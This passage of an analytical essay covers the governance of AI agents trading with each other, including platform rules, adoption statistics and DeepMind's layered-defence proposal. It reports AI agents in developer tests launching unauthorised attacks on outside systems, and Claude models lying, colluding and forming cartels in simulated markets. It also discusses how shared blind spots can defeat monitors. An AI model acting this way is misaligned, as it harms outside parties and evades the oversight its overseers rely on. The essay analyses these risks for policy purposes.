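A platform could add rules of conduct. Stock exchanges already ban orders that a trader never intends to carry out. The tinned-food platform might require agents to keep a booking for at least an hour, or to stop and ask their principals after three failed attempts. It could check whether agents obeyed without knowing their goals. But such rules work best for conduct that someone has foreseen, and they apply only on the platform that sets them.

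The groundwork for common rules is also incomplete. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues listed gaps that weaken other controls, including gaps in standards for agents' identities and in methods for testing groups of agents.

### Whether adoption is slow enough

How much these gaps matter depends on how fast agents spread. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, reported by CNA in June 2026, 52 per cent of respondents in the financial sector were adopting agents, with 29 per cent running pilots and 23 per cent past that stage. These figures do not measure how fast adoption is growing, how much work the agents do or how often they deal with other companies' agents.

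Many firms are still cautious about what they let agents do. The FSB found little evidence of generative AI trading without human involvement. Its draft describes a bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to block them, but staff approve every rule before the bank uses it. JPMorgan's plans for 2026 included using agents that run for hours, but its chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. Optimists expect companies to behave this way, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulation would be harder if companies adopted AI too fast for regulators to act in time.

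Slow adoption also gives less warning of failures between agents than of failures by single agents. Suppose a market has a million deals a year, buyers and sellers meet at random, and one in 10,000 deals between two agents goes badly wrong. If 5 per cent of buyers and 5 per cent of sellers use agents, 2,500 deals have an agent on both sides, and the most likely number of failures in a year is zero. If both shares rise tenfold, to 50 per cent, agents make a hundred times as many deals with each other, and about 25 of those 250,000 deals go wrong.

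Buyers and sellers do not meet at random. If a few platforms have agents on both sides from the start, failures will appear there while most of the economy still relies on people. Regulators could learn a lot from those platforms if the operators report what goes wrong.

The incidents of 2026 partly test whether small failures lead to better practice. Regulators acted quickly, and the FSB strengthened its advice on agents only four months after its draft. According to CNA, the FSB attributed the change to the comments it had received, firms' growing interest in agents and the particular risks of the technology. CNA mentions the attack on Hugging Face as background, but does not establish that it influenced the FSB, though it may have. The new advice also concerns how banks oversee their own agents, whereas the attack came from agents that a developer was testing.

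Unauthorised activity during developers' tests is a problem for the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly when people use AI, not when companies develop it. Yet Hugging Face was attacked during a developer's own test, and Martin reports that tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute all led to unauthorised activity against outside systems. A retailer that waits ten years before using agents can still be a target.

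An optimist can reply that failures should appear in tests, and that better isolation of the test computers would have prevented the harm. This is reasonable, but it makes outsiders' safety depend on developers' security instead of customers' caution. Developers also don't always fix a problem permanently after a small failure. Anthropic changed Claude's training after Claude models formed cartels in a simulated business, but later Claude models lied and colluded in the same series of tests.

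### Controls beyond any one organisation

Reid and colleagues examine who can act on each risk. They find that more of the controls are beyond a company's reach as its agents move from its own systems to shared platforms and the open web. They also identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but they make no policy recommendations.

A gap of this kind could appear if a food platform bans a supplier for faking delivery confirmations and the supplier joins another platform under a new name. The supplier could not do this if all the platforms shared their ban lists and checked identities. But one platform might prefer not to take part. Suppose it would earn £50,000 a year in commission from banned suppliers, while their frauds would cost ten platforms, including this one, £10,000 each in lost trade. It would still make £40,000, even though the frauds would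 cost the ten platforms £100,000 in total.

This example counts against the claim that existing arrangements are enough, but it does not refute the optimists' claim that regulation can work, since a law could require every platform to share its list. Such a law would be harder to enforce if the platforms were in different countries, because a dishonest supplier could move to wherever the rules were weakest.

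The gaps may be wider than this analysis suggests. Reid and colleagues do not examine failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules, although a principal who profits from an agent's misconduct has a reason to break them. They also do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents. They warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. For instance, reading agents' messages helps only while the agents write in language people can understand.

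Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more general answer, which they call resilience. Because nobody can predict every risk, they want society to prepare to limit the damage. They favour several regulators over one, and usually want the people closest to each use of AI to control it. Local control suits harms that a deployer can see and stop. For mass cancellations and matched prices, someone also needs to see what all the agents are doing together. A regulator could do this by collecting data, without controlling the agents.

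Resilience also requires companies to use a variety of models. If many rely on the same one, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread among computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want more competition between models. However, evidence suggests that different developers' models often make the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit of variety. Companies would still need reserves, such as spare stock and staff who can take over when agents fail.

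### Markets designed for agents

Economic theory also suggests that agents could reduce some conflicts. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle a dispute over a resource by bargaining, if their rights are clear and bargaining costs little. For example, two suppliers might want the same lorry, which is worth £80 to one and £50 to the other. If the second supplier has booked it, the first can pay £65 to take over the booking, and each gains £15. A total gain of £30 may not be worth two managers' time, but agents could make the deal for pennies and would then have no reason to keep cancelling each other's bookings.

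Easy bargaining mainly helps the people who take part in it. Shoppers take no part in suppliers' negotiations, and agents that can easily agree on who gets a lorry can also easily agree to raise prices, so someone still has to decide which agreements to allow.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose markets with such limits built in. They take the pessimists' worry seriously, and think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of specialised agents. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them, while a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can do something that none of them can do alone. If a far larger network became generally capable in this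 way, developers might not detect it by testing their own models, and people might not recognise it immediately.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: market design, basic safety for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The agents' market would be separate from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their payments, code and messages before these affected the real world. Monitoring would include looking for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone. Tomašev and colleagues think keeping groups of agents safe is more like governing a system than giving one agent the right values, but they still want developers to make each agent safe.

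The proposal assumes an operator can keep agents inside the market. Some agents already use the open web, and their owners would need a reason to accept a more restricted place to trade. The proposal also relies on people to check a large volume of work, so they would have to either approve it slowly or approve it without proper checks, the same choice Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Tomašev and colleagues say they are planning for a large future network, not today's agents.

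They also acknowledge that the layers' failures need to have largely unrelated causes. If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events and the misses are unrelated, all four miss one event in 10,000. But if a common cause makes all the layers succeed or fail together in 5 per cent of events, all four miss about one event in 200. Such a cause is plausible if the agents and the programs that monitor them run on models with the same blind spots.

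These markets would also take time to build. The cost of connecting agents currently helps keep the network small. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if standards such as MCP bring that cost close to zero, adoption could rise suddenly and outpace the safeguards. Standards that let agents work together can therefore weaken the protection that slow adoption gives. Developers can already use common message formats, but work on identifying agents and testing groups of them lags behind. Platforms could narrow this gap by admitting only agents with a verified owner who has accepted rules of conduct, even if connecting agents then takes longer.
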